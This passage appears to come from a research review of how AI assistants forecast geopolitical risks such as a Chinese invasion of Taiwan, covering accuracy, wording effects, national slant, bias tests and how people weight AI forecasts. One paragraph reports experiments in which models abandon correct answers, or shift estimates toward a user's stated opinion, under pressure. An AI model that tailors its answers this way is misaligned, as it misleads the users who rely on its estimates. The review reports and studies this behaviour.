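The models did worst on the questions for 3 March, when nine countries were already involved. All five gave high odds that the war would spread further. Claude scored 0.35 and Gemini 0.42 on that day's three escalation questions, worse than they would have scored by answering 50% to each. On 27 February, the day before the attack, GPT-5.4 and Gemini had leaned the other way, treating reports of progress at talks in Geneva as a sign that Washington might prefer diplomacy. Claude put more weight on the size of the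 US military build-up.

These scores are hard to interpret because, unlike the Brier score, an average absolute gap rewards exaggeration. If the true chance of an event is 30%, a forecaster who says 30% can expect a score of 0.58, while one who says 0% can expect 0.70. The researchers acknowledge that bold answers can inflate the scores, and they give more weight to their reading of the models' arguments. Some of the questions were loosely worded, and the researchers counted any event that had not happened by the time of writing in March as a "no", even if it could still happen. No human forecasters answered the questions for comparison.

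Testing models on a war that actually broke out is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in Taiwan, because a model that predicted war in every crisis would have done well on 27 February. Measuring false alarms requires tense periods that ended without a war, and every Taiwan Strait crisis since the 1950s has ended without an invasion of the main island.

### What a single reply is worth

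Most of the good results come from systems built for forecasting. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, discards what is old or irrelevant, and runs several models. Another model then evaluates their reasoning and produces a final probability. An ordinary chat reply usually involves few of these steps.

Metaculus also enters simple bots that search for news, put the same short prompt to a model five times and combine the answers. One of these bots won the tournament in early 2025. In spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173, which suggests that more elaborate systems now forecast better. When Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, all eight did better at the higher one. An assistant may therefore forecast more accurately in its slower "thinking" mode than in its fast mode.

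*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) is the closest test of an assistant answering without search. It gave six models only the wording of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions and asked for a probability on each. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability for every question would have scored 0.216, so the Claude models did 11% to 15% better than that baseline. Search would probably have improved their scores. Assistants now run on newer models, but these are not necessarily better forecasters, since Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1.

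The same test includes separate results for geopolitics. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) does too, and it tested 2025 models on 25 questions in each of six categories. The table gives Brier scores for forecasts made without search.

| Model | Study | Geopolitical questions | Score on geopolitics | Score on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Li, Li and Cong | 34 | 0.102 | 0.183 |
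| Claude Opus 4.6 | Li, Li and Cong | 34 | 0.229 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Li, Li and Cong | 34 | 0.147 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Li, Li and Cong | 28 | 0.138 | 0.189 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Karkar and Chopra | 25 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | Karkar and Chopra | 25 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Five of the six models did better on geopolitics than overall, but this is weak evidence against the idea that geopolitics is unusually hard for AI. Geopolitical questions often ask whether something dramatic will happen by a certain date, and usually it does not. If 15% of the 34 questions had resolved "yes", a forecaster who answered 15% to all of them would have scored 0.13, better than three of the four Claude models in that test. The samples are also too small to rank models. Opus 4.6's score was more than twice as bad as Opus 4.1's on the same 34 questions, and a few confident mistakes would produce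 that difference.

Giving a model news can make its forecasts less accurate. When Karkar and Chopra added up to ten news extracts to each question, the share of correct yes-or-no answers on geopolitics fell for three of the four models and stayed the same for GPT-5. With 25 questions per category, each drop amounts to between one and three more wrong answers. In one example, a model was asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. It correctly answered no, but switched to yes after reading headlines that described such tariffs as likely. An assistant that searches for news about Taiwan during a week of military exercises could make the same mistake, because alarming reports will fill the results.

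Companies could probably improve their assistants' forecasts by training the assistants to forecast. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small model on about 52,000 forecasting questions they generated from news articles. The model then matched much larger commercial models, and its answers became better calibrated and more consistent. The team used news partly because the forecasting sites have too many questions about US politics. Most tests of AI forecasters have the same skew because they take their questions from those sites.

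### How far the wording moves the number

The probability that China will invade Taiwan by 2030 and the probability that it won't should add up to 100%. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 with web search many pairs of opposite questions like these, asking each question separately. The root-mean-square gap between the sum of the two answers and 100% was 28 percentage points for market questions (from a mean squared gap of 0.0773) and 13 points for dataset questions.

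Squaring gives extra weight to the largest gaps, so the gap on a typical pair was probably smaller, and it may be smaller still for very unlikely events. But even a ten-point gap would matter in a forecast about Taiwan. An assistant that gave 8% for an invasion and 82% for no invasion would imply a risk of 8% or 18%, depending on which question the user asked.

Averaging ten runs on each question roughly halved these contradictions and improved the Brier score by 6.6%. The researchers, some of whom work for the investment firm Bridgewater, did better with a small model trained to read the reasoning behind several related forecasts and adjust them together. That model removed more than 80% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Both methods require many more runs than an ordinary chat reply.

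Earlier studies were more reassuring. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that calibration stayed stable when the prompt changed and that most models handled logically related markets correctly. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that different prompts barely changed average accuracy, though one written by a superforecaster made it worse. Individual forecasts can still shift a lot. If a new prompt raises half of the forecasts by five points and lowers the other half by five, average accuracy may hardly change. So a clever prompt is unlikely to improve an estimate much, but two users who phrase the same question differently may get different estimates.

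The user's opinion may also affect the estimate. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reviews experiments in which models abandoned correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" and were swayed more by an opinion the user stated as their own than by one attributed to someone else. A user who writes "I think war is coming" could therefore get a higher probability than one who only asks how likely war is.

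Wording can change what a model recommends even when the probability stays the same. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models identical odds, described as either possible gains or possible losses, and the models gave riskier advice when the wording stressed losses. The effect was about five times as large when the chance of a good outcome was 20% as when it was 80%.

An assistant may also infer who is asking from the language of the question. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT, Claude and Gemini models rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages and found that the language changed their assessments. These experiments only suggest that a stated audience or a change of language could change an assistant's estimate of the probability of war, because they tested ratings, advice and factual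 answers rather than forecasts. A company could test this directly by asking its assistant the same forecasting question about Taiwan in English and Chinese, with and without a stated nationality, a few hundred times in each condition.

### Why a track record cannot settle a small risk of war

Suppose each of many possible wars has a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 2% every time understates the risk by more than half, but their expected Brier score is only (0.05 − 0.02)² = 0.0009 worse per question than that of a forecaster who says 5%.

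Luck can easily hide a difference that small. The 2% forecaster scores better by 0.05² − 0.02² = 0.0021 when a war does not happen, and worse by 0.98² − 0.95² = 0.0579 when one does. The difference on a single question therefore has a standard deviation of 0.06 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.013, which is 14 times the average difference. The 2% forecaster scores better overall whenever fewer than 3.5% of the possible wars happen, which occurs about one time in four with 100 questions.

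Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by √n. For the expected gap of 0.0009 to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, n has to be about (1.96 × 0.013 / 0.0009)², or roughly 800. Even then, luck would keep the observed gap below the threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 1,650 questions. Larger errors are much easier to expose:

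| Forecast when the true chance is 5% | Expected loss in Brier score | Questions needed for 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0009 | about 800 |
| 10% | 0.0025 | about 290 |
| 15% | 0.0100 | about 75 |

A logarithmic score, like Metaculus's, penalizes low forecasts more heavily when the event happens, but distinguishing a 2% forecast from a 5% one would still take about 600 questions.

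The tests of AI on geopolitics had 25 to 42 questions each, and most of those were not about whether a war would start. Asking about Taiwan every month for ten years would yield 120 forecasts, but they would not be independent, because the same leaders, armies and alliances affect them all. If researchers could find 50 unrelated pairs of hostile countries each year, each with a 5% chance of war, they would need 16 years to collect 800 questions, far longer than any model stays in use.

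A record of wars could therefore show within a few years that an assistant's forecasts were about three times too high, but not whether 2% or 5% was the better estimate. The electronics firm needs to know which is better because its threshold is 4%.

Researchers can partly test an assistant's estimate of the chance that China will invade Taiwan without waiting to see whether it does. They can check immediately whether the assistant's answers about Taiwan contradict one another, and reject estimates that change with the wording of the question. They can also score its forecasts of more common events, such as border clashes, new sanctions and large military exercises, and gather hundreds of results within a year or two. Accurate forecasts of those events would be a reason to take its invasion estimate more seriously, but a border clash may have very different causes from a decision to invade.

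## Whether a probability on a disputed question takes a side

A supporter and an opponent of Taiwanese independence can both put the chance of a Chinese invasion by the end of 2027 at 5%. No event will settle their disagreement about who ought to govern the island, but their forecast is a claim about what China will do. In January 2028 both will get the same Brier score, and either would score worse on average by adjusting the number to help a cause. On this view, an assistant that answers "5%" does not take a side in the dispute.

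The two may still draw opposite conclusions from the number. One may think the risk is low because American arms deter Beijing, and the other may think such a small risk makes the arms unnecessary. The 5% alone supports neither conclusion. A forecast is therefore different from an opinion, but this assumes that both people have accepted the same question, and the question itself can be quite political.

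### The event, its name and its referee

Beijing uses the word "reunification", which implies that Taiwan is already part of China, while "invasion" suggests an attack on someone else's territory. If two questions differ only in which word they use and have identical resolution criteria, they describe the same event and should get the same probability, but a reader in Beijing or Taipei may object to the word before reading the number.

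Even a test of such wording can take a side. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in Chinese and English. An answer failed if it contained phrases such as "reunification of the motherland" or "One China principle", so it could fail merely for reporting Beijing's position. To pass, it also had to acknowledge the sovereignty of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and an official in Beijing would have set different criteria for passing.

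An assistant can mostly avoid taking a side by estimating the chance of a physical act, such as China landing troops on Taiwan's main island. If China's coast guard stopped ships bound for Taiwan, Beijing might call it a customs inspection and Taipei might call it a blockade, which is traditionally an act of war. An assistant can estimate the chance that China turns back half of the island's cargo ships for a week without deciding which label is right.

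Someone also has to decide whether the event happened. The Good Judgment Open question about the Pratas Islands asks whether Taiwan's government will accuse China of a landing, so it leaves the decision to that government. In the war in Ukraine, Polymarket settles contracts on the capture of towns by using frontline maps from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, and DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, according to *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026). A forecast that Russia will take a town by June is therefore a forecast of what those maps will show, and Moscow may announce the capture weeks before they do. Everyone would probably agree that a full-scale invasion of Taiwan had happened, but two governments could give incompatible accounts of a clash between patrol boats.

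The choice of events can also favor one side. If users ask an assistant twenty questions about Chinese attacks and none about American troop deployments, its answers can each be fair and still give a one-sided picture overall. The assistant therefore has a reason to mention related events, but little reason to refuse the original question.

### Motives and "if" questions

Two forecasters with the same satellite images can disagree about the chance of a war over Taiwan because one thinks Beijing would fight only to stop a declaration of independence and the other thinks Xi Jinping wants the island during his own rule. These are factual beliefs, but they tend to go with political views, and neither direct observation nor a single outcome can settle which is right. An assistant that gives a probability of 8% should say which motive it assumed, so that a user who assumes another can adjust the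 figure.

Forecasts come closest to policy opinions when they answer conditional questions. Readers are likely to compare the answer to "How likely is an invasion if the US sells these arms?" with the chance of an invasion without the sale. Many would mistake any difference between the two figures for the effect of the sale, as they would with an American promise to defend Taiwan.

Models' answers about such effects differ along national lines. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a formal US commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. On a scale from −2 (most favorable to China) to +2 (most favorable to the United States), five American models averaged +0.82 and five Chinese models averaged −0.68, the widest gap among seven topics. If a model predicts that the commitment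 would preserve peace, it should also give a lower probability of war with the commitment than without it, so a national slant could directly affect its conditional forecasts.

### Slant by country and language

To separate a model's position from a habit of agreeing, Guey and colleagues gave the models each statement and its reverse, so that a model that agreed with both scored zero. Mistral's model tended to agree with statements but was neutral overall. Across all topics, every Chinese model leaned toward China, with an average score of −0.75. The American models averaged +0.12, with scores on both sides of zero. All 11 models moved toward China when the questions were in Mandarin, by 0.84 points on average. Asking in Portuguese moved them by only 0.12, so most of the effect was specific to Mandarin.

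The companies' training may cause part of the national difference. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes how a model answers. The models chose which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral before post-training and favored China at odds of about 18 to 1 afterward. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's country, but a split at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight if each direction were equally likely.

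Other tests contradict the rule that models simply side with their makers. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 models, half American and half Chinese, refused to help users gain power or take it from others. Both groups were somewhat more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others. When the researchers swapped the American and Chinese sides, refusal rates changed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

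The language results are also mixed. Ko found that DeepSeek's chat model passed five of ten questions in Chinese but only one in English, the opposite of the pattern in Guey and colleagues' data. In Mehmetcik (2026), *The Shibboleth Effect*, six models role-played an invented maritime crisis in English and Turkish. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4's use of threats rose from 0.65 in English to 0.77 in Turkish, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.48 to 0.19. Each model played only one country, so the role may explain some of the difference between models. Two other studies found that language had little effect. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) found that switching the prompt out of English barely changed the scores that models gave countries for the strength of state and society. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026)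 found that maps of models' country biases looked much the same in English, Russian and Chinese.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, is the best-known test of AI foreign policy advice. It gave seven models 66,473 questions, made by inserting different countries into 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. When the choice was between using force and not using it, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended force that often to China, Russia or India.

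These numbers do not show what the models would forecast. A model may advise Beijing against force and still forecast that Beijing will use it. Or its recommendations may match its forecasts of what each government would do, in which case it might also understate the chance of a Chinese attack. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios have no objectively right answer. They tested only in English, and developers have since replaced all seven models.

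### Tests that ask for probabilities

Few studies have asked models for probabilities and then checked which side the errors favored. Khandoga and colleagues come closest, using 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine from January 2025 to January 2026, 65 of them about territory. Three models estimated how the market price would move, first from basic market information and then with a price chart, English-language news, a war map and traders' comments added.

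With the basic information, the models put the chance of Russian captures an average of 2.0 percentage points above the later market price. The added English material raised this gap to 3.4 points. Adding Ukrainian military sources to that material reduced the gap in all three models but did not reliably make their forecasts more accurate.

About 89% of the news articles came from Western media, largely in countries that back Ukraine, yet they shifted the forecasts toward Russian success. Khandoga and colleagues attribute this to coverage that focuses on Russian attacks. The models' written reasoning uses "advances into" 77 times for Russia and never for Ukraine. A forecast can therefore shift toward one side's victory without reflecting any sympathy for that side, and a user who read the higher number as a pro-Russian opinion would be mistaken.

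The size of the error is less certain than its direction. The market prices were themselves 3.5 points too high compared with outcomes, but only three of the 65 territorial questions resolved "yes", and two more captures at the same prices would have removed nearly all of that excess. The study also reports that when English material raised a forecast, the change was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. The rate expected by chance might not be 50%, however, because most prices drift toward zero when most towns hold out.

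A general tendency to answer "yes" can also look like a national slant. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that, on 568 resolved questions, GPT-4o overstated the chance of "yes" by 11.8 percentage points on average, Gemini by 14.0 and Claude by 7.1. If most questions about China concern whether it will attack someone, a model with this tendency will seem hostile to China.

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) offers a way to measure such a habit without waiting for outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure in 60 everyday situations such as an exam. GPT-5.4's two answers added up to about 110% on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to about 92%. The total measures how far a model overstates whatever the question asks about. Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100% optimism, which is doubtful because a model that gave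 60% to both success and failure would favor neither. Differences between models were 4.7 times as large as differences between languages, measured by variance. That is mildly reassuring about prompt language, though results from everyday situations may not carry over to questions about Taiwan.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from a charged liberal wording to a charged conservative one. One of OpenAI's models grades the answers for five kinds of bias. The examples in the last column apply these kinds of bias to Taiwan and are not OpenAI's.

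| Kind of bias | What OpenAI penalizes | Possible example in a Taiwan forecast |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view on political grounds | Calling a user's 30% estimate warmongering |
| User escalation | Amplifying the user's political slant | Raising 8% to 20% because the user sounds alarmed |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own | "I'd put it at 8%, and Washington is to blame" |
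| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one view where several are legitimate | Giving 8% with only the reasons for alarm |
| Political refusal | Declining to engage without a valid reason | "I can't discuss the chance of a war" |

A bare "I'd put it at 8%" probably does not count as personal political expression under OpenAI's definition, which concerns political opinions. The estimate is the model's own, but it is about what will happen. The definition does not mention forecasts, though, so a grader could decide otherwise. Quoting a Polymarket price is safer because the model attributes the estimate to someone else. Refusing to give any likelihood could also lower the model's score, unless OpenAI's Model Spec, which makes objectivity the default, justified the refusal.

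OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors on its test for bias, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed signs of bias. The test's topics came largely from US party platforms, and OpenAI ran it in American English without web search. It would therefore miss the kind of slant that news articles introduced into the Ukraine forecasts.

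*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test made up of 1,350 pairs of requests for help, each pair written from opposing political positions. A Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful, whether they acknowledge the other side, and whether either is a refusal. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic published these scores while the White House's AI adviser was accusing it of pushing liberal ideology (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*).

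Anthropic's test does not penalize a model for giving its own estimate. Anthropic does train Claude to avoid personal opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control, but a probability of war is a different kind of statement. A model could even pass the test while giving inconsistent forecasts. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that people exaggerate the danger to Taiwan, and another asks for an essay arguing the opposite. If Claude gave its own estimate as 3% in the first essay and 20% in the second, both essays could be equally thorough and the pair could pass. Anthropic also says it focused on American politics and did not assess international politics.

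### The US order on neutral AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer requests for facts or analysis accurately and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

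The budget office followed in December with guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which told agencies to write both principles into new contracts and update their purchasing rules by March 2026. Agencies may ask sellers for bias test results and details of any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued instructions for applying it. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting sellers evaluate their own models and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

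Neither principle forbids giving a percentage. An honest probability is one way to acknowledge uncertainty, and a user who asks for a forecast has prompted it. The rules do not cover ordinary consumers' use of ChatGPT or Claude. They also exempt national security systems, where officials would be most likely to ask about Taiwan, though the guidance encourages agencies to apply it to those systems too.

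The greater difficulty is who decides what counts as bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) noted that the order's definition leans toward the government's position on contentious issues, such as diversity programs. If officials publicly called an invasion of Taiwan unlikely and a model gave 25%, an agency might treat the disagreement as evidence of bias. If the government were instead asking Congress for more weapons, it could as easily object to a low number.

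### Telling a slanted forecast from an unwelcome one

Researchers could score a model's errors by side. Before any outcomes are known, they would sort questions into events that would be successes for China and events that would be successes for the United States or its partners, then average the stated probability minus the outcome in each group. If a model overstates Chinese successes by 9 points and American ones by 3, its general lean toward "yes" is half the sum, or 6 points, and its slant toward Chinese success is half the difference, or 3 points.

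Such a slant takes many questions to detect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Claude had a Brier score of 0.16, which corresponds to a typical error of √0.16, or 40 percentage points, on a single question. With n independent questions divided equally between the sides, the standard error of the slant is 0.4/√n, so a 3-point slant reaches 1.96 standard errors at about 680 questions. The researchers should also score human forecasters or a market on the same questions. If China has an unexpectedly bad year, everyone will have overestimated its chances of success, and only an error larger than other forecasters' would be evidence that the model is slanted.

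A slant found this way may have an innocent cause. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), models estimated the results of American polls from the 2024 election campaign. Many put Kamala Harris's favorable rating at 60% to 80% or more when polls were close to even, while their errors on Donald Trump were smaller and were too high or too low depending on the poll. According to the study, skewed training data could explain this without any political preference. Whatever the cause, a user who relied on the Harris estimates would have been misled.

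Swapping country names, a common method in bias research, works poorly for testing whether forecasts are biased. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 5,600 pairs of legal scenarios in which the attacker and the victim changed places. Every model treated the two versions less evenly for countries in conflict or tension than for fictional or uncontested ones. A model that called one country's action a "security operation" and the other's an "invasion" would clearly be biased, because the legal facts are the same. But China and Taiwan differ in size, armed forces and aims, so a model may be right to give different probabilities of each attacking the other.

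Changing the language of the question or the name of the event is a better test, because neither change affects what China will do. A company could ask its assistant about the same landing in English and Mandarin, calling it an "invasion" in some prompts and "reunification by force" in others. If the Mandarin prompts averaged 4% and the English ones 12%, at least one set of answers would be slanted. If every combination of language and wording averaged about 12%, and the model's past errors favored neither side, a government's dislike of the figure would not be enough to show that it was biased.

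## How people use a number that an AI gives them

An assistant's forecast doesn't affect a user who ignores it, so the value of an estimate of the chance of war over Taiwan depends partly on how far people move their own estimates toward it. Experiments have found that people sometimes move too little and sometimes too far.

### A good assistant and a biased one

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested how using a chatbot affects people's forecasts. They recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023 and kept 991 after excluding those who failed an attention check or never used the chatbot. Each person forecast six quantities, rather than probabilities, for the end of December, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea that month and the price of a dollar in rubles.

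Each person got one of three chatbots at random. The good assistant was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to work like a superforecaster, starting from base rates and giving a range. The biased assistant was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group got a much weaker model with instructions not to forecast. None could search the web. After one compulsory exchange, people could use their chatbot as much or as little as they liked.

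The table gives the errors in units of the control group's standard deviation, and lower is better. One question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network, had a large effect on the results.

| Chatbot | Average individual error | Same, without the bitcoin question | Error of the group's median | Same, without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
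| Biased assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The good assistant reduced individual errors by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. The similar results were surprising because the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. When the researchers asked each assistant directly, the biased one estimated almost six times the true number of sea arrivals, while the good one's estimate was 20% too high.

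The bitcoin question explains part of the surprise. Some people apparently confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin and gave answers that were far too low. Users of the biased assistant gave much higher answers, which were closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The researchers dropped the question only after seeing the data, so this result is less reliable than one from a planned analysis.

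People with a biased assistant still beat the control group. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable assistant made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that someone who doesn't know how many commercial flights operate in a day can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, while even a badly biased assistant gets the order of magnitude right. An assistant can help less in this way with probabilities, because most people already know that an invasion of Taiwan next month is unlikely.

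The experiment also can't isolate the effect of hearing a number, because the control chatbot refused to forecast and was a weaker model than the others. Nobody in the study worked without a chatbot, so people using the biased assistant might still have done worse than people working alone.

The researchers had expected the assistants to make people's forecasts more alike and so make the group as a whole less accurate. The median of a crowd's forecasts is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts because people's separate errors cancel out, but errors that everyone takes from the same chatbot do not. Over all six questions, neither assistant made the group's median less accurate. Without the bitcoin question, however, the median forecast of the biased assistant's users had nearly twice the error of the control group's, even though the users were individually more accurate.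 The researchers drew no firm conclusion, and they tested the accuracy of the medians, not how much individual forecasts varied.

### How far a user should move

Psychologists measure reliance by the weight on advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the adviser's that the person then covers. Suppose a user thinks the chance of an invasion is 20%, hears 5% from an assistant and gives it a weight of 0.6. The user moves nine of the fifteen points:

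20% + 0.6 × (5% − 20%) = 11%

A weight of 0 means ignoring the assistant and a weight of 1 means adopting its number.

Moving from 20% to 11% improves the forecast if the true chance is below 15.5%, the midpoint between the two. If the true chance is 10%, the move reduces the user's expected Brier score by 0.0099. If it is 20%, as the user first estimated, the move adds 0.0081. Nobody can tell which case applies to a single question, so a weight should be judged by how it performs over many questions.

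Suppose a user's estimates typically miss the true chance by 12 percentage points and the assistant's by *a* points. Suppose also that the two sets of errors are unrelated and that neither tends to be too high or too low. If the user combines the two estimates, giving the assistant's a weight of *w* and their own a weight of 1 − *w*, the result typically misses by √((1 − w)² × 12² + w² × a²) points. The error is smallest when *w* is 12² / (12² + a²).

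| Assistant's typical error | User's error after a weight of 0.6 | Best weight | User's error after the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 5.4 points | 0.90 | 3.8 points |
| 8 points | 6.8 points | 0.69 | 6.7 points |
| 12 points | 8.7 points | 0.50 | 8.5 points |
| 20 points | 12.9 points | 0.26 | 10.3 points |
| 30 points | 18.6 points | 0.14 | 11.1 points |

Giving the assistant's estimate a fixed weight of 0.6 is nearly ideal when the assistant is somewhat more accurate than the user. That weight gives up much of the benefit of an excellent assistant, and it makes the user's forecasts worse once the assistant's errors are more than about one and a half times the user's. A weight of 0.3 is safer because it helps until the assistant's errors are 2.4 times the user's. Adopting the estimate outright helps only if the assistant is the better forecaster. A user who doesn't know how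 accurate the assistant is has a reason to move part of the way toward its estimate.

Combining the two estimates helps less when the user and the assistant share sources. If they are equally accurate but have read much of the same news, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a weight of 0.6 leaves an error of 10.5 points, compared with 8.7 if their errors were uncorrelated.

The right weight to give a forecast also varies by question. Someone who has read one headline about Taiwan should probably move most of the way toward a competent forecaster's estimate, while someone with inside knowledge should move much less.

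### What weight people give

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people identical advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. When participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, they moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from people. Participants showed the same preference in other tasks, such as forecasting a pop song's rank. This contradicts the common belief that people distrust machine judgment, though other studies have found that people quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

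One of the experiments compared members of the public with US national security professionals whose work included forecasting. The professionals gave less weight to advice than the public did, whether it came from an algorithm or a person, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The sample was small, and participants saw only a number labelled as an algorithm's, whereas a chatbot could also give reasons for its estimate. Still, the people most likely to act on a forecast about Taiwan may give it too little weight.

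More recent experiments suggest that people give AI advice considerable weight when forecasting. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made a forecast, saw advice and then revised. When two AI sources advised them, participants gave their own first judgment about a third of the weight in their final forecasts. At that weighting, a user who starts at 20% and hears 5% from two assistants ends at 10%. If the two assistants learned from much the same material, the second adds little evidence, and the user may have moved further than the evidence justifies.

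The same average weight can result from very different behavior. An average of 0.6 could mean that everyone moves 60% of the way to the assistant's number, or that six people in ten adopt it and the other four ignore it.

People's reactions also depend on what they already believe. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, recorded 60,252 pairs of beliefs before and after people received an AI recommendation, which was given in words instead of numbers. People who were already nearly certain hardly changed their beliefs when the AI agreed with them, but changed them a lot when it disagreed. People with beliefs in the middle changed them less than the nearly certain people the AI disagreed with.

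Someone who knew that the AI was right 70% of the time would do the opposite. By Bayes' theorem, a person who is 50% sure should move 20 points, to 70% or 30%, while a person who is 95% sure should fall only to 89% when the AI disagrees. The participants did not know how the AI produced its recommendations, which may justify some of the difference. But if people treat probability estimates the same way as recommendations, an assistant that puts the chance of war at 8% could have the largest effect on users who were sure that war was coming.

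People may like advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed with an adviser how much money to give to charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but their donations were the same with AI advice, human advice or none. A donation depends largely on a person's values, so this result may not apply to forecasts. Still, it suggests that users' ratings of how helpful an answer was may not show how much they relied on it.

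### Combining human and machine forecasts

A company or agency can use past results to set how much weight the machine's number gets, instead of leaving that to the user. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by the US intelligence research agency behind the earlier forecasting tournaments, tried this in 2019. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes one team's system, which 547 people used over eight months. Another 538 people forecast on a separate platform without machine help. The 398 questions ranged from elections and battle deaths to the price of gasoline in Nairobi. The machine forecasts came from statistical models that extended past trends, not from language models.

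The best hybrid forecast had a Brier score of 0.3065, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2. This was about 10% better than the best human-only forecast, which scored 0.3398. About 31% of the improvement came from a better method of combining the human forecasts, about 66% from adding the forecasts of the system's own users, and only about 3% directly from adding machine forecasts. Some of the users had seen machine forecasts and may have learned from them, but the hybrid could also draw on all 1,085 people, about twice as many as the human-only forecast.

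Seeing a model's forecast helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. The top quarter of results was better among people who saw the model than in the control group, but the median result was slightly worse. Researchers let a further group adjust the model's settings, hoping this would increase trust, but hardly anyone adjusted them. Schoenegger and colleagues, by contrast, found that their chatbots helped more and less skilled people equally. A chatbot that explains itself may be easier for a novice to use than a trend line, or their measure of skill, based on three short questions, may have been too crude to reveal a difference.

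Language models can improve existing forecasts even when they are less accurate on their own. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) combined four language models with existing forecasts from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models on 4,974 resolved questions. The best single model was less accurate than the existing forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.0946 against their 0.0757 after a correction for calibration. Combining the models with the existing forecasts lowered the score to 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement.

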